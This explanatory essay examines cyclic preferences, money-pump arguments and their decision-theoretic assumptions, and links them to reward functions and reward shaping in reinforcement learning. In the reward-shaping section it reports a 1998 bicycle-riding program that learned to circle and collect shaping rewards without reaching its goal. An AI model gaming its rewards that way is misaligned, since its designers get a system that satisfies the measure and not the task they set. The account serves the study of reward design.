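Nostalgebraist points out that reinforcement learning, in which agents learn to act from numerical rewards, has separate names for the concepts that an arrow combines. The standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, introduces them in its opening chapter and defines them formally in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The table applies these concepts to the example with γ = 0.9, counting a state's value from the moment the agent arrives there.

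| Question | Name | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| How good is it to be in a state for one step? | reward function | C 3, A 1, B 0 |
| Where can the agent go from each state? | transition function | A to B, B to C, or stay |
| How good is it to arrive in a state, given everything that can follow? | value function | C 30, B 27, A 25.3 |
| What does the agent do in each state? | policy | from A to B, from B to C, stay in C |

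The one-shot arrows follow the order of the rewards, and the arrows that allow for later choices follow the order of the values. The two orders differ on A and B.

The word "greedy" has a similar double use. In the textbook's sense, a greedy agent picks whatever looks best one step ahead. If it judges the next step by reward, it stays in A forever. If it judges by value, it goes to B and then to C, because the value of B already includes what comes after. Sutton and Barto state the general result that an agent that is greedy with respect to the optimal value function acts optimally. A rational agent therefore always follows its arrows if they rank options by value, but not always if they rank them by reward. Below, "greedy" describes an agent that follows its one-shot preferences.

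This vocabulary has a limitation that matters here, which is that a reward function on states cannot express a cycle, for the same reason that no utility function can. If the strength of the agent's preference for one state over another is the difference between their rewards, the strengths around a loop of three states must cancel:

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives a test for whether a reward function can fit a set of preferences. If the measured strengths of preference around some loop do not add up to zero, no reward function fits them.

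*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to the scores that developers use to train language models on people's judgments. These scores cannot match a majority's preferences if those preferences form a cycle. The paper also shows that if at least three people rank a set of responses at random, the probability of a majority cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

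The textbook lets a reward depend on the action and the next state as well as the current state, so an agent could get a reward of 1 for each move from A to C, from C to B and from B to A, and nothing for staying put. Its best policy is then to go round the cycle forever. One commenter reads the arrows this way, as moves the agent likes to make for their own sake. Such an agent gets what it wants by continuing to move, but it has no cyclic preference among A, B and C.

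Reinforcement learning therefore helps to separate preference from action, but it cannot be used to work out what an agent with cyclical preferences should do, because its theory starts from numbers that such an agent cannot supply. Bowling and colleagues assume transitivity as an axiom, commenting briefly that "no coherent goal can involve cyclical preferences", which is the claim in question.

### Where greedy movement ends

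A greedy agent can follow an arrow only if the move is available, so what happens to it depends only on the arrows in the preference graph whose moves are available. If those arrows contain no loop, every walk along them ends, for the reason already given. Conversely, if they contain a loop, some walk along them never ends. This converse is part of a theorem in *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games* (Milchtaich, 2026). Milchtaich states the theorem for games and credits it to earlier authors, but the proof uses only the finiteness of the graph.

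An agent without a preference cycle must therefore stop, whichever moves are available, but it may stop in a poor state. In the example with the detour, the greedy agent would stay in A however valuable C was.

An agent with a preference cycle may also stop trading. If the café won't let her trade C for B, the first coffee drinker (A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A) ends with C, whichever cup she starts with.

In some graphs, a walk can either end or go on forever. Liu and colleagues describe four responses, three of which form a majority cycle while the fourth beats each of the others. The café equivalent is to add a cup D that the first drinker prefers to A, B and C. Whichever of those three she holds, she would trade it for either the next cup in the loop or D. If she always takes the next cup in the loop, she never stops. If she picks between the two at random, she reaches D after two trades on average and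 stays there. Milchtaich calls such a graph "weakly acyclic", because from every state at least one walk comes to an end. An agent can therefore have a best option even if its preferences contain a cycle.

Endless movement does not prove that anyone has cyclic preferences. In *Preference graphs*, Biggar and Shames (2025) use "preference graph" to mean a diagram of a game in which each point is a combination of the players' strategies and each arrow is a change of strategy that gives one player a better outcome. In the game Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. If the players take turns improving their position, they cycle through the same four combinations forever, although each player has consistent preferences.

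### Is the cycle to blame?

Nostalgebraist concludes that when an agent with cyclic preferences ends up badly off, the cause is its inability to plan. The assumption that leads to this outcome also makes an agent with a sensible ranking stay in A when it could have had C.

The two failures differ, however, because the agent that stays in A misses an improvement but is no worse off than when it started. One commenter's intuition is that a greedy agent should never end up worse off than it began. This is true of agents without cycles. If an agent followed arrows from a state s to a state t and yet preferred s to t, there would also be an arrow from t to s, which would complete a cycle.

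With a cycle, it happens as soon as the world blocks the last step. Suppose the first coffee drinker starts with cup B, and the café will exchange B for A and A for C but will not take C back. If she is greedy, she goes from B to A to C and has to keep C, although she prefers the cup she started with. She has not paid anyone a cent. (The usual money pump also charges her, so that even a complete circuit leaves her worse off.)

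This loss results from her cycle, her greedy choices and a café that won't take C back. Nostalgebraist is right about the café, and says that any problem with a cycle must involve "contingent properties of the world". Planning can also prevent the loss, as Nostalgebraist says. If the drinker foresees that she would exchange A for C, she can treat the first offer as a choice between B and C, and keep B. But the claim that the loss is caused by her lack of foresight and not by the cycle goes too far, because a greedy drinker with a ranking would have been safe in the same café.

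How far ahead an agent must look to avoid ending up worse off depends on the length of its preference cycle. In Rabinowicz's example with a hundred options, an agent prefers one option to another only if the first ranks higher in 99 of 100 aspects. Suppose this agent starts at x₁ and can move to x₂, then x₃ and so on up to x₁₀₀, with no way back. The only option it likes less than x₁ is x₁₀₀, so it has to look 99 moves ahead to see a reason not to keep moving.

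Nostalgebraist calls an agent that cannot plan "kind of stupid", which is fair for a loop of three but less fair for long loops, because complete planning is often infeasible. Sutton and Barto note that backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and that a fast computer would need thousands of years to compute all their exact values.

Nostalgebraist concedes a further difficulty. The diagram shows that a planner should not follow the arrows to the end, but it doesn't show where the planner should stop. Perhaps nothing counts as planning when every state is worse than some other state.

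### When the agent does not know what comes next

Planning also requires some idea of the future, and the best reply to nostalgebraist considers an agent without one. A commenter describes an agent holding a voucher whose only use is to be exchanged for one of three goods at a fixed later time. Suppose the first coffee drinker holds a voucher for cup A, and someone offers to swap it for a voucher for C if she also pays a cent. She prefers C to A by more than a cent's worth, and she knows nothing about any later offers. Should she accept?

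It is hard to see what she could do except accept. The commenter argues that if preferring C to A is not a reason to make even this trade, it is unclear what makes it a preference. But suppose she accepts, and someone then offers her B in exchange for C and a cent, and later A in exchange for B and a cent. She never has a sequence of offers to plan around, and if the same reasoning holds each time, she ends up with a voucher for A, as at the start, and is three cents poorer.

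The reply raises a problem for the one-shot meaning of an arrow. Real choices almost never come with a guarantee that no others will follow, so an agent that follows an arrow only when it has that guarantee will almost never follow one. The natural remedy is to let the agent follow the arrow whenever it has no particular reason to expect further offers, but then the drinker makes all three trades.

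She might instead estimate how likely further offers are. Another commenter imagines a waiter who rolls a die before making a pizza. On a six, the customer may change the flavour for a dollar, and the waiter rolls again. On any other number, the order stands. Each offer has a five in six chance of being the last, so it is nearly a one-shot choice. The commenter argues that a customer with cyclic tastes will pay for every change, given a modest assumption about how her preferences extend to uncertain prospects. If the waiter rolls three sixes in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 216, she pays three dollars to get back to her first flavour. If further offers were likely, she would have a reason to wait.

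The commenter with the vouchers admits that the argument also applies to agents without cycles. An agent with the ranking C ≻ B ≻ A might give up B for A because it expects A to be easier to exchange for C. If it keeps being wrong about this, a trader can profit from it too. But that agent loses because it has a false belief about a sequence of trades. If it treated each offer as the last, it could never end up with something it likes less than what it started with, by the argument about loops given above. The coffee drinker loses simply by treating each offer as the last. Her cycle makes her depend on knowing what is coming in a way that an agent with a ranking does not, and this is a better case against cycles than the observation that a greedy agent goes round and round.

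Losing money this way still doesn't prove that she is irrational. A stranger who doesn't know her tastes is unlikely to make those three offers in that order, and a trader who plans them knows something she doesn't. People with perfectly good rankings also lose money to better-informed people. The standard argument therefore assumes that the agent knows every offer in advance, which rules out ignorance as an explanation for the loss but also lets the agent plan.

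## The standard money pump and what it assumes

The money-pump argument first appeared in print in a defence of transitivity, in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955). The paper proposes conditions that any rational ranking of options must meet, and illustrates transitivity with a Mr. S., who can have any of three jobs in a university department.

| Job | Rank | Salary |
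|---|---|---|
| A | full professor | $5,000 |
| B | associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | assistant professor | $6,000 |

Mr. S. prefers A to B, and B to C, because in both cases the higher rank matters more to him than $500. He prefers C to A because $1,000 matters more to him than rank. Davidson and colleagues grant that each reason may be good. They mainly object that he cannot choose rationally among the three jobs, since whichever one he picks, he prefers another.

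They then add a story, which they credit to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. The department head notes that Mr. S. prefers B to C and offers him the associate professorship for a small payment. Mr. S. pays $25. The head then offers him the full professorship, and Mr. S. pays another $25 and starts to leave, satisfied. The head calls him back, having just realized that Mr. S. would rather have C than A, and offers to arrange that too, for a price.

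### Putting the money into the picture

Suppose the first coffee drinker (A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A) is greedy and would pay more than a dollar for each swap she likes. A₁₀ means that she holds cup A and $10. A trader offers to swap her A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging a dollar each time.

| After | She holds | Compared with A₁₀, she finds this |
|---|---|---|
| no trades | A₁₀ | – |
| one trade | C₉ | better |
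| two trades | B₈ | worse |
| three trades | A₇ | worse |

She ends with the cup she started with and $3 less.

In *a confusion about preference orderings*, nostalgebraist asks what harm the cycle does. If A, B and C already include everything the drinker cares about, it does none, even though she is never content with the cup she has. Each time she returns to A, she is exactly as well off as when she left it, however many times she has gone round. A commenter compares her to someone who wants to travel endlessly from Chicago to New York to San Francisco and back, which may be silly but is not illogical.

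If she also cares about money, the letters alone leave something out. The states are now A₁₀, C₉, B₈, A₇ and so on, and the trades no longer form a circle. Nostalgebraist pictures them as a corkscrew, with money as the height, so that each lap takes her to the same cup further down. Her preferences still form a loop:

A₁₀ ≻ A₇ ≻ B₈ ≻ C₉ ≻ A₁₀.

The arrow that closes this loop runs from A₇ to A₁₀. Nobody would question that preference, but she cannot make the move because she would have to get $3 from nowhere. If she could, a full circuit would again be harmless. The café blocked one move in the same way when it refused to take cup C back, and a trader who charges for each swap blocks one wherever the drinker starts.

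The charge could be a wasted hour just as well as a dollar. Gustafsson calls an option a "souring" of A, written A−, if it is exactly like A except that it is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about. The world could in principle offer a free move from A− back to A, but an agent that could replace for free anything it lost would have little reason to mind losing it.

### The price of a swap

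The drinker loses money only if she is willing to pay. To ensure that she is, Gustafsson assumes a condition he calls Unidimensional Continuity of Preference. Under this condition, if an agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers some souring X− to Y. The idea is that a strict preference always has some margin, however small. Without this condition, an agent could avoid every pump by preferring never to pay for anything.

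The trader does not have to charge for every swap. In Gustafsson's version the first two swaps are free and the trader charges only for the last, so the agent goes A → C → B → A−. Only one of the agent's preferences therefore needs a margin. Wherever that preference lies in the loop, the trader can offer free swaps until the agent reaches the matching swap, then charge for it.

The forum post *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* describes an agent with no margins. It swaps B for A whenever the swap is free, but not if it must give up a dollar, a cent or anything else it values. The trader might instead ask for a dollar with a tiny probability. The author replies that the agent may refuse even this, and that the trader cannot make the probability arbitrarily small, because he needs a physical device to produce such an unlikely event. A commenter suggests that a cheap lottery ticket would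 be good enough in practice. The author answers that one chance in a billion may still be too high, since only the agent's preferences determine what is low enough.

This way out is consistent but narrow. The author concedes that the agent is almost indistinguishable from one that is indifferent among A, B and C. It must also lack a margin at every step of the loop, since a margin at a single step would be enough for the trader. Mr. S. is unlikely to be such an agent, because he cares about professorial rank and $1,000 a year.

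The trader can take the drinker round the cycle many times only if she keeps paying as she gets poorer. At some point she may value her remaining dollars more than the sugar and stop trading. But the argument does not depend on ruining her, because after one cycle she already has less than she could have kept without paying.

### Changing tastes and past trades

Gustafsson holds the agent's preferences fixed throughout the trades. A person whose tastes change, like the adviser with a different ranking each day, could make the same three swaps without ever having cyclic preferences. Davidson and colleagues would reconsider their verdict on Mr. S. if he changed his mind about A and C after his first two choices.

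A commenter on nostalgebraist's essay uses an example to distinguish changing tastes from cyclic preferences. Someone likes to wear green at weekends and red on weekdays, and pays a dollar every Saturday and every Monday to swap shirts. Nobody is exploiting her, because she gets the shirt she wants each day. But suppose she trades tickets for the shirt she will wear next Monday, and for that day she prefers green to yellow, yellow to red and red to green. A trader can then charge her to go round the cycle of tickets before Monday comes, as with the coffee vouchers, even though her tastes haven't changed.

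The trader also relies on the drinker to ignore how she got where she is. At the last offer she compares B₈ with A₇ and prefers A₇. If she refused because she had A₁₀ a moment ago, the trader would not get his third dollar. Gustafsson excludes such refusals by assuming that only the options an agent can still reach should affect its choice. (An agent might also care about its history for its own sake, but then A₇ after three trades is a different outcome from A₇ without them.)

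Refusing at that point would do her little good, because it would leave her with B₈, which is worse than A₁₀ in both cup and money. She is better off than at the start only after the first trade, when she holds C₉. She would have to stop there to benefit from remembering her past trades, but at that stage she has nothing to regret.

### What the agent knows

The story about Mr. S. does not meet the requirement that the agent know every offer in advance. He walks away satisfied after his second payment, so he evidently does not expect a third offer.

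The story is easy to repair if the department head announces all three offers at the start, but Mr. S. must then know exactly what is coming and ignore it. Gustafsson himself finds the standard version unconvincing because an agent that used its foresight would turn down some of the trades.

Looking at whole plans is not enough to protect her. A naive agent considers every plan open to it and starts on one that looks good, without asking whether it will later carry the plan out. If the drinker is naive, she sees that she can end with A₁₀, C₉, B₈ or A₇, depending on how many trades she accepts. Each is worse than one of the others, so she needs a rule for choosing among them. Gustafsson uses a rule that rejects an option X only if the agent prefers some other option Y to X, and also prefers Y to everything she prefers X to.

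The rule rejects A₇ because she prefers A₁₀ to it, and A₁₀ also beats B₈, the only holding that A₇ beats. (This assumes that she prefers C₉ to A₇, which is plausible because she prefers C to A and would have more money.) The rule does not reject B₈, because B₈ beats C₉, and neither A₁₀ nor A₇, the two holdings she prefers to B₈, beats C₉. She may therefore plan to accept two trades and stop with B₈. Once she has made them, A₁₀ is out of reach and no longer counts against A₇. When the third offer comes, she therefore compares A₇ with B₈ and accepts, ending with the only holding she had ruled out at the start.

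This result is weaker than the one for greedy choice, because the rule permits her to aim for B₈ but does not require it. She could also plan to keep A₁₀, refuse every offer and lose nothing.

### Prices that do not add up

So far the drinker has lost money because of a cycle among the cups. A greedy agent can lose money even if its ranking of the cups is transitive. Suppose a different customer prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. She values A at $3 more than B, and B at $3 more than C, but A at only $4 more than C. She starts with C and $10, and the trader makes each offer a cent better than her limit.

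| Trade | Price | She now holds |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | C and $10.00 |
| C for B | she pays $2.99 | B and $7.01 |
| B for A | she pays $2.99 | A and $4.02 |
| A for C | she receives $4.01 | C and $8.03 |

Apart from the three cents, she loses $2 a lap.

This is consistent with the earlier result about greedy agents without a preference cycle, because her preferences do contain a cycle, though only among holdings that include money. She prefers each holding in the table to the one above it, and the first to the last. A consistent ranking of the goods doesn't guarantee consistent preferences once money is involved, because a ranking leaves out how strong the preferences are.

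Let d(X, Y) be the amount by which she values X above Y, so that d(Y, X) = −d(X, Y). The most a trader can take from her on the lap C → B → A → C is

d(B, C) + d(A, B) + d(C, A) = 3 + 3 − 4 = 2.

If the sum were negative, the trader could still take her money by going round the loop the other way. If she valued A at $7 more than C, he would charge her $7 to swap C for A, then pay her $3 to swap A for B and $3 to swap B for C, and she would lose a dollar. Greedy trading is safe on every loop only if the price differences round each one sum to zero.

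That happens exactly when all the prices come from a single value function v, with d(X, Y) = v(X) − v(Y). The terms round a loop then cancel, as they did for rewards. Conversely, suppose every loop sums to zero. Give C the value 0 and every other option X the value d(X, C). For the loop through X, Y and C,

d(X, Y) + d(Y, C) + d(C, X) = 0,

and so d(X, Y) = d(X, C) − d(Y, C) = v(X) − v(Y). The customer in the table fails this test because steps of $3 and $3 would make A worth $6 more than C, and not $4.

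A strict preference cycle is the extreme case, because all the differences round the loop are positive and so cannot cancel. If A is worth $3 more than B, B $3 more than C, and C $4 more than A, the trader can take up to $10 a lap.

These calculations assume that the agent buys and sells at the same price. People often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. If the customer would pay only $4 to go from C to A but demanded $6 to go back, the trader in the table would make nothing. This reluctance would protect her, but it would also make her refuse $5 to go from A to C, a trade she would like by her own valuation.

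### The link to reward shaping

The same arithmetic appears in reinforcement learning, where designers often give a learning program small extra rewards for progress, a practice known as reward shaping. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm described a program that was learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, with extra rewards for getting closer. Because the extra rewards summed to more than zero around a loop, the program learned to ride in a loop and collect them repeatedly.

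Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s, and adds a reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for each move from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. They proved that rewards of this form never change which policy is best. They also proved that any other added reward may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had established a similar result in 1975, and Ng and colleagues added the partial converse.

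Without discounting (γ = 1), the extra reward for a move is just the difference between two potentials, so the rewards round any loop cancel, as the customer's prices would if they came from a single value function. Discounting complicates this. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, show that the extra rewards along a path of T steps from s₀ to s_T add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

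The total depends only on where the path starts, where it ends and how long it is. A lap therefore earns no more than waiting at the starting point for the same number of steps.

Jenner and colleagues compare such rewards to force fields in physics where the energy needed to travel between two points does not depend on the path. They also prove a converse for discounted rewards over endless paths. If all paths from the same starting state earn the same total, the rewards must come from a single potential. A commenter on nostalgebraist's essay interprets money pumps similarly. An agent might value each arrow separately and add up the values along its route, or it might have a value that depends only on its current state. The commenter reads money-pump arguments as meant to show that an agent's value should depend only on its current state.

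The algebra is the same, but the bicycle program did well by the rewards it received, while its designers did not get what they wanted. The customer feels $2 better off each lap, but she loses money she would rather have kept. The theorem of Ng and colleagues also concerns the best policy, which takes all later rewards into account, whereas the customer loses money because she judges each trade separately. So the theorem does not imply that a customer who plans ahead will lose money if her prices do not add up.

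### Pumps without a strict cycle

The drinker who cares only about taste (A ∼ B ∼ C ≻ A) has intransitive preferences but no strict cycle. Davidson and colleagues thought that plain swaps were enough to show what is wrong with preferences like hers. They argue that someone who finds each option in a long series exactly as good as the next will exchange the first for the last through equal swaps, even though he thinks the first is better. But an indifferent person can also refuse an equal swap, so a trader cannot rely on him to accept each one.

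As described earlier, small charges can break the ties and turn her preferences into a strict cycle, provided that she always prefers the cheaper of two cups she ranks equal, however small the saving. Gustafsson also gives a method that avoids this assumption by replacing the cups with gambles, for example on a wheel that can stop on red, blue or green.

| Gamble | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
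| G₁ | A | B | C |
| G₂ | B | C | A |
| G₃ | C | A | B |

If the wheel stops on red or blue, the drinker is indifferent between what G₁ and G₂ give her. If it stops on green, G₁ gives her C and G₂ gives her A, and she prefers C. Gustafsson assumes a dominance principle, under which an agent should prefer a gamble that is better in some possible event and no worse in any other. So the drinker should prefer G₁ to G₂, and for the same reason G₂ to G₃ and G₃ to G₁. The trader can then run the ordinary pump with gambles in place of cups. The method also works for the drinker whose preferences are A ≻ B ≻ C ∼ A.

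Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, objects that this conversion does not always succeed. His milder point is that the trader cannot control the agent's beliefs. If the drinker is certain that the wheel will never stop on red, she is indifferent between G₃ and G₁, so her preferences no longer form a strict cycle. Mongin calls the remaining preferences a well-behaved ordering, but G₁ ≻ G₂ ≻ G₃ ∼ G₁ is still intransitive, and the trader could try again with a wheel that she thinks might stop on red.

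His more serious point is that an agent's preferences may depend on the event that decides the gamble. He imagines a rock climber choosing whether to climb Mont Blanc (4,810 m), Monte Rosa (4,633 m) or Gran Paradiso (4,061 m) in a year's time. The climber notices only large differences between climbs, so he prefers Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso but is indifferent between Monte Rosa and either of them. He has these preferences only if his fitness turns out to be fair. If it is excellent, he will find all three equally dull, and if it is mediocre, equally horrendous. If the gambles depend on his fitness, he has a strict preference between only one pair of them, and there is no cycle.

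The obvious remedy is to base the gambles on a coloured wheel instead of his fitness. Mongin replies that the climber would still be uncertain about his fitness, so each colour would cover cases in which his preferences differ. But the dominance principle still produces the full cycle in this example if the climber thinks all nine combinations of three colours and three fitness levels are possible. For any two of the gambles, he is indifferent in eight combinations and has a strict preference in the ninth, where his fitness is fair and the wheel stops on one particular colour.

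Mongin's objection does hold for a climber whose preferences reverse with his fitness. Suppose he prefers Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso if he is fit, and Gran Paradiso to Mont Blanc if he is not. When the wheel stops on a colour for which one gamble offers Mont Blanc and the other Gran Paradiso, each gamble is better at one level of fitness and worse at the other, so the dominance principle does not apply.

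## What counts as an outcome

The goods in a money pump usually have short names, such as "cup A" or "the associate professorship". Whether the agent who trades them has a preference cycle depends on what those names stand for. "Cup A" could mean holding cup A at a particular moment, or a whole course of events in which the agent holds cup A at some point. Some agents who seem to cycle through momentary states have consistent preferences about courses of events.

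### Histories and momentary states

One of nostalgebraist's commenters holds that, strictly speaking, preferences compare complete histories of the world, past and future. Take again the traveller who wants to circle endlessly from Chicago to New York to San Francisco and back, and who in each city would rather be in the next one. Suppose she ranks itineraries for the coming year and puts circling first, settling in New York second and staying in Chicago last, which is an ordinary ranking. She then prefers one kind of history and has no cycle of preferences among the three cities. She pays for every flight, but the airline isn't exploiting her, because she likes a year of circling best even after the fares are deducted.

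The woman who pays a dollar each time she switches between red on weekdays and green at weekends is in the same position. Suppose a day in the right colour is worth $1.50 to her.

| How she spends the week | Days in the right colour | Paid | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| red on weekdays, green at the weekend | 7 | $2 | $8.50 |
| red throughout | 5 | nothing | $7.50 |
| green throughout | 2 | nothing | $3.00 |

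She pays because the best week costs $2. If a day in the right colour were worth less than a dollar to her, she would wear red all week and keep her money.

Her preferences over the tickets for next Monday's shirt, by contrast, do form a cycle: she prefers red to green, green to yellow and yellow to red. Suppose a trader leads her around the cycle, from the red ticket back to the red ticket, and she pays a dollar in total. Even when described in full, the resulting history differs from the one in which she refused every offer only in that she swapped some tickets and has a dollar less. Unless she cares about the swaps themselves, she prefers the history in which she refused. The trading ends before Monday, so she never wears a yellow or green shirt along the way that could make up for the lost dollar.

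A trader could exploit the traveller in the same way if she had cyclic preferences among itineraries. In spring, he might sell her vouchers for circling in one direction next summer, circling in the other or staying at home. Preferences among histories can therefore be cyclic too, but watching an agent move from state to state is a poor way to find these cycles.

### The triviality objection

If outcomes can include anything at all, the coffee drinker (A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A) has an easy defence. She can say that she never chose among three cups. Write A|B for "cup A when the alternative is B". Her choices then show only that

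A|B ≻ B|A, B|C ≻ C|B and C|A ≻ A|C.

These are six different outcomes with three separate arrows between them, and there is no loop.

The same defence works for any agent. For each menu S and each option x on it, let u(x, S) be 1 if the agent chooses x from S and 0 if it doesn't. The agent then maximizes u, whatever it chooses. For a series of choices, we can assign a utility of 1 to the history that the agent brings about and 0 to every other history. By this standard, even an agent that loses all its money to a money pump has maximized its utility.

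*Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) quotes Amos Tversky's 1975 warning that, without constraints on how one interprets outcomes, "the theory becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints". Such a theory could not be used to predict choices or give advice.

Yet some redescriptions are plainly correct. The economist Amartya Sen imagined someone who takes the middle-sized of three pieces of cake, but takes the smallest when the largest is missing. She takes the second-largest piece each time to be polite. If we describe her options only by their size, she seems to reverse her preference between the middle-sized piece and the smallest, because that description leaves out her reason for choosing.

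Baccelli and Mongin object that such redescriptions save the axioms too easily. The rule here is that an option chosen from a larger menu should also be chosen from any smaller menu that contains it. If the description of each piece includes what else was on the plate, the two menus have no option in common, so the rule never applies. They prefer a redescription that, together with the rule, implies the guest's choices.

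One of the descriptions they discuss seems to achieve more than they allow. It labels the pieces "smallest", "next-to-largest" and "largest". With three pieces, the guest chooses from all three labels. With two, she chooses between "next-to-largest" and "largest", so the smaller menu is part of the larger one. She takes the next-to-largest piece both times, as the rule requires, and would have broken the rule by taking the largest of the two. An axiom that relates different choices has content only if the same outcome can come up in more than one of them. This description meets that condition because many plates have a next-to-largest piece, whereas "the middle-sized piece, when a smaller and a larger one were also there" can occur on only one kind of plate.

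### Which differences count

Gustafsson proposes a rule for deciding when two outcomes are the same. He treats them as the same if and only if rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between them. He illustrates the rule with a case that goes back to the philosopher John Broome. A man would rather stay at home than go to Rome, and would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering. But if he has to choose between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences look cyclic, but they form a ranking if cowardice is part of the outcome:

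home, not a coward ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home, a coward.

Suppose, however, that the man distinguishes outcomes by what the alternative was. He says that he also prefers mountaineering to staying at home when the only alternative is Rome. Now he does have a cycle:

home when the only alternative is Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home when the only alternative is Rome.

But no trader can exploit it, because once mountaineering is on offer, Rome is no longer the only alternative to staying at home. Gustafsson replies that it is plausibly rational for the man to care about cowardice, but not about the mere fact that Rome was the alternative. By Gustafsson's rule, staying at home when the only alternative is Rome is therefore the same outcome as staying at home without being a coward. A trader could offer the man a choice between that outcome and mountaineering, perhaps after he has proved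 his courage on a harder climb, so the pump is possible again.

Under this rule, the coffee drinker cannot explain away her preference cycle just by saying that one lump chosen over two is a different outcome from one lump chosen over three. The taste and the amount of sugar are the same, so she would have to name some other difference that it is rational to care about.

The drinker who cares only about taste is a problem for the rule. If rationality requires her to be indifferent between cups that taste the same to her, then one lump and two lumps are the same outcome, and so are two and three. But one and three are different outcomes, which is impossible if "the same" means identical. Gustafsson replies that the drinker can tell one lump from two indirectly, because she can taste the difference between one and three but not between two and three. The lawn-crosser could similarly compare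 the lawn with a picture of it untouched.

A more serious problem is that somebody has to decide what it is rational to care about. Gustafsson accepts that his restrictions go beyond a purely formal theory. Many philosophers follow David Hume in thinking that preferences can be irrational only if they are inconsistent with each other, and they will not want to rule out a preference simply because it is odd. They can still insist that an agent settle on one description of its options. If "home", "Rome" and "mountaineering" capture everything the man cares about, he has a cycle. If he also cares about cowardice, he should say so before he chooses, rather than when someone points out the cycle. This makes it harder to explain a cycle away afterwards, but it doesn't help against an agent that says from the start that it cares about what was on every menu.

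James Dreier, another philosopher, counts two outcomes as different only if the agent actually prefers one to the other. According to Baccelli and Mongin, he objects to relying only on what it would be rational to prefer because an unusual preference might make sense of someone's choices even though she doesn't have it. The man in Broome's case, for example, might never have thought about cowardice. Baccelli and Mongin think Dreier's principle is the best available, but that it can be hard to apply. One can ask the guest whether she was being polite, but it is much harder to find out whether a gambler thinks of winning nothing with regret and winning nothing without regret as two different prizes.

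### Do people have preferences over histories?

Nostalgebraist doubts that preferences are about complete histories. Nobody has to choose between two full specifications of the rest of her life, and someone who did would have no immediate preference between them. She would have to work one out from her preferences about the events in each history, which are the preferences that people have and use. Nostalgebraist also argues that if decision theory were only about complete histories, people would have dismissed money-pump arguments at once as a misunderstanding, because these arguments follow an agent with lasting preferences through several choices.

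The commenter who proposed histories replies that an agent is indifferent to most of their details. Someone who prefers $100 to $10 does not care what state the universe was in five billion years ago, so we can treat all the histories in which she gets $100 as a single outcome. Each choice she makes then helps determine which of these groups the actual history belongs to. So histories can represent a series of choices, as the shirt-ticket example also shows. But in that example only Monday's shirt and the dollar matter, which are the sort of thing nostalgebraist says people have preferences about. The two sides are therefore closer than they seem. We can always describe a choice in terms of histories, but money-pump arguments work only if agents care about a few features that many histories share.

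In a reply to Baccelli and Mongin, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests that people use the name "expected utility theory" for two projects. One assigns utilities to everything an agent cares about, and the other assigns them only to material goods. Cycles are much easier to find among material goods, but they are weaker evidence of irrationality, because the agent may care about something other than those goods.

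### Outcomes under a description

Bermúdez (2022), in *Rational framing effects*, argues that how an agent describes an outcome can matter even if the agent knows that two descriptions fit the same events. On this view, people have preferences about "framed" outcomes, meaning outcomes seen in a certain way. The main example is Agamemnon, whose fleet lies becalmed on its way to Troy. A prophet says that the wind will return only if he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. According to Bermúdez, Agamemnon has these preferences:

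following Artemis's will ≻ failing his ships and people ≻ murdering his daughter.

Agamemnon knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez calls Agamemnon's preferences "quasi-cyclical" and distinguishes them from cyclic preferences, which he thinks there are good reasons to call irrational. If the two descriptions count as different outcomes, the preferences form a ranking with no cycle. If they count as one outcome, Agamemnon prefers the sacrifice to refusing and also prefers refusing to the sacrifice, which the definition of strict preference rules out.

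In the usual laboratory experiments on framing, people rate the same thing differently because they don't notice that two descriptions are equivalent, and they typically revise their ratings when someone points this out. Agamemnon has both descriptions in mind and still rates the same thing differently. Bermúdez argues that this can be rational, because a complex situation may call for a complex response, and some reasons have force only within the frame that brings them out.

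Several critics reply that this describes a conflict within the agent, not a pair of opposed preferences. Fisher (2022), in *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality*, argues that there is no good reason to restrict the agents' preferences to framed outcomes, because the agents know that both frames describe the same outcome. Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, think Bermúdez confuses preferences over outcomes with preferences over aspects of outcomes. Agamemnon can value obedience and hate murder without having two preferences about the sacrifice as a whole.

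Dohrn (2024), in *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?*, asks how we could tell that someone has quasi-cyclical preferences. Bermúdez's other example is Macbeth, who wants the throne but also feels bound to protect King Duncan. Macbeth kills Duncan, which suggests that he preferred to, and a contrary wish or a later change of mind can explain his remorse. Dohrn grants that looking at a hard choice under several frames can be a rational way to deliberate. But Bermúdez says that cyclic preferences are irrational because the agent always prefers something else to what it chooses. Dohrn points out that this is equally true of quasi-cyclical preferences, so they cannot guide a choice any better.

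If preferring X to Y means that one would choose X when X and Y are the only options, the critics are right. Agamemnon cannot obey Artemis without killing his daughter, so he has only two options, and he cannot strictly prefer each to the other.

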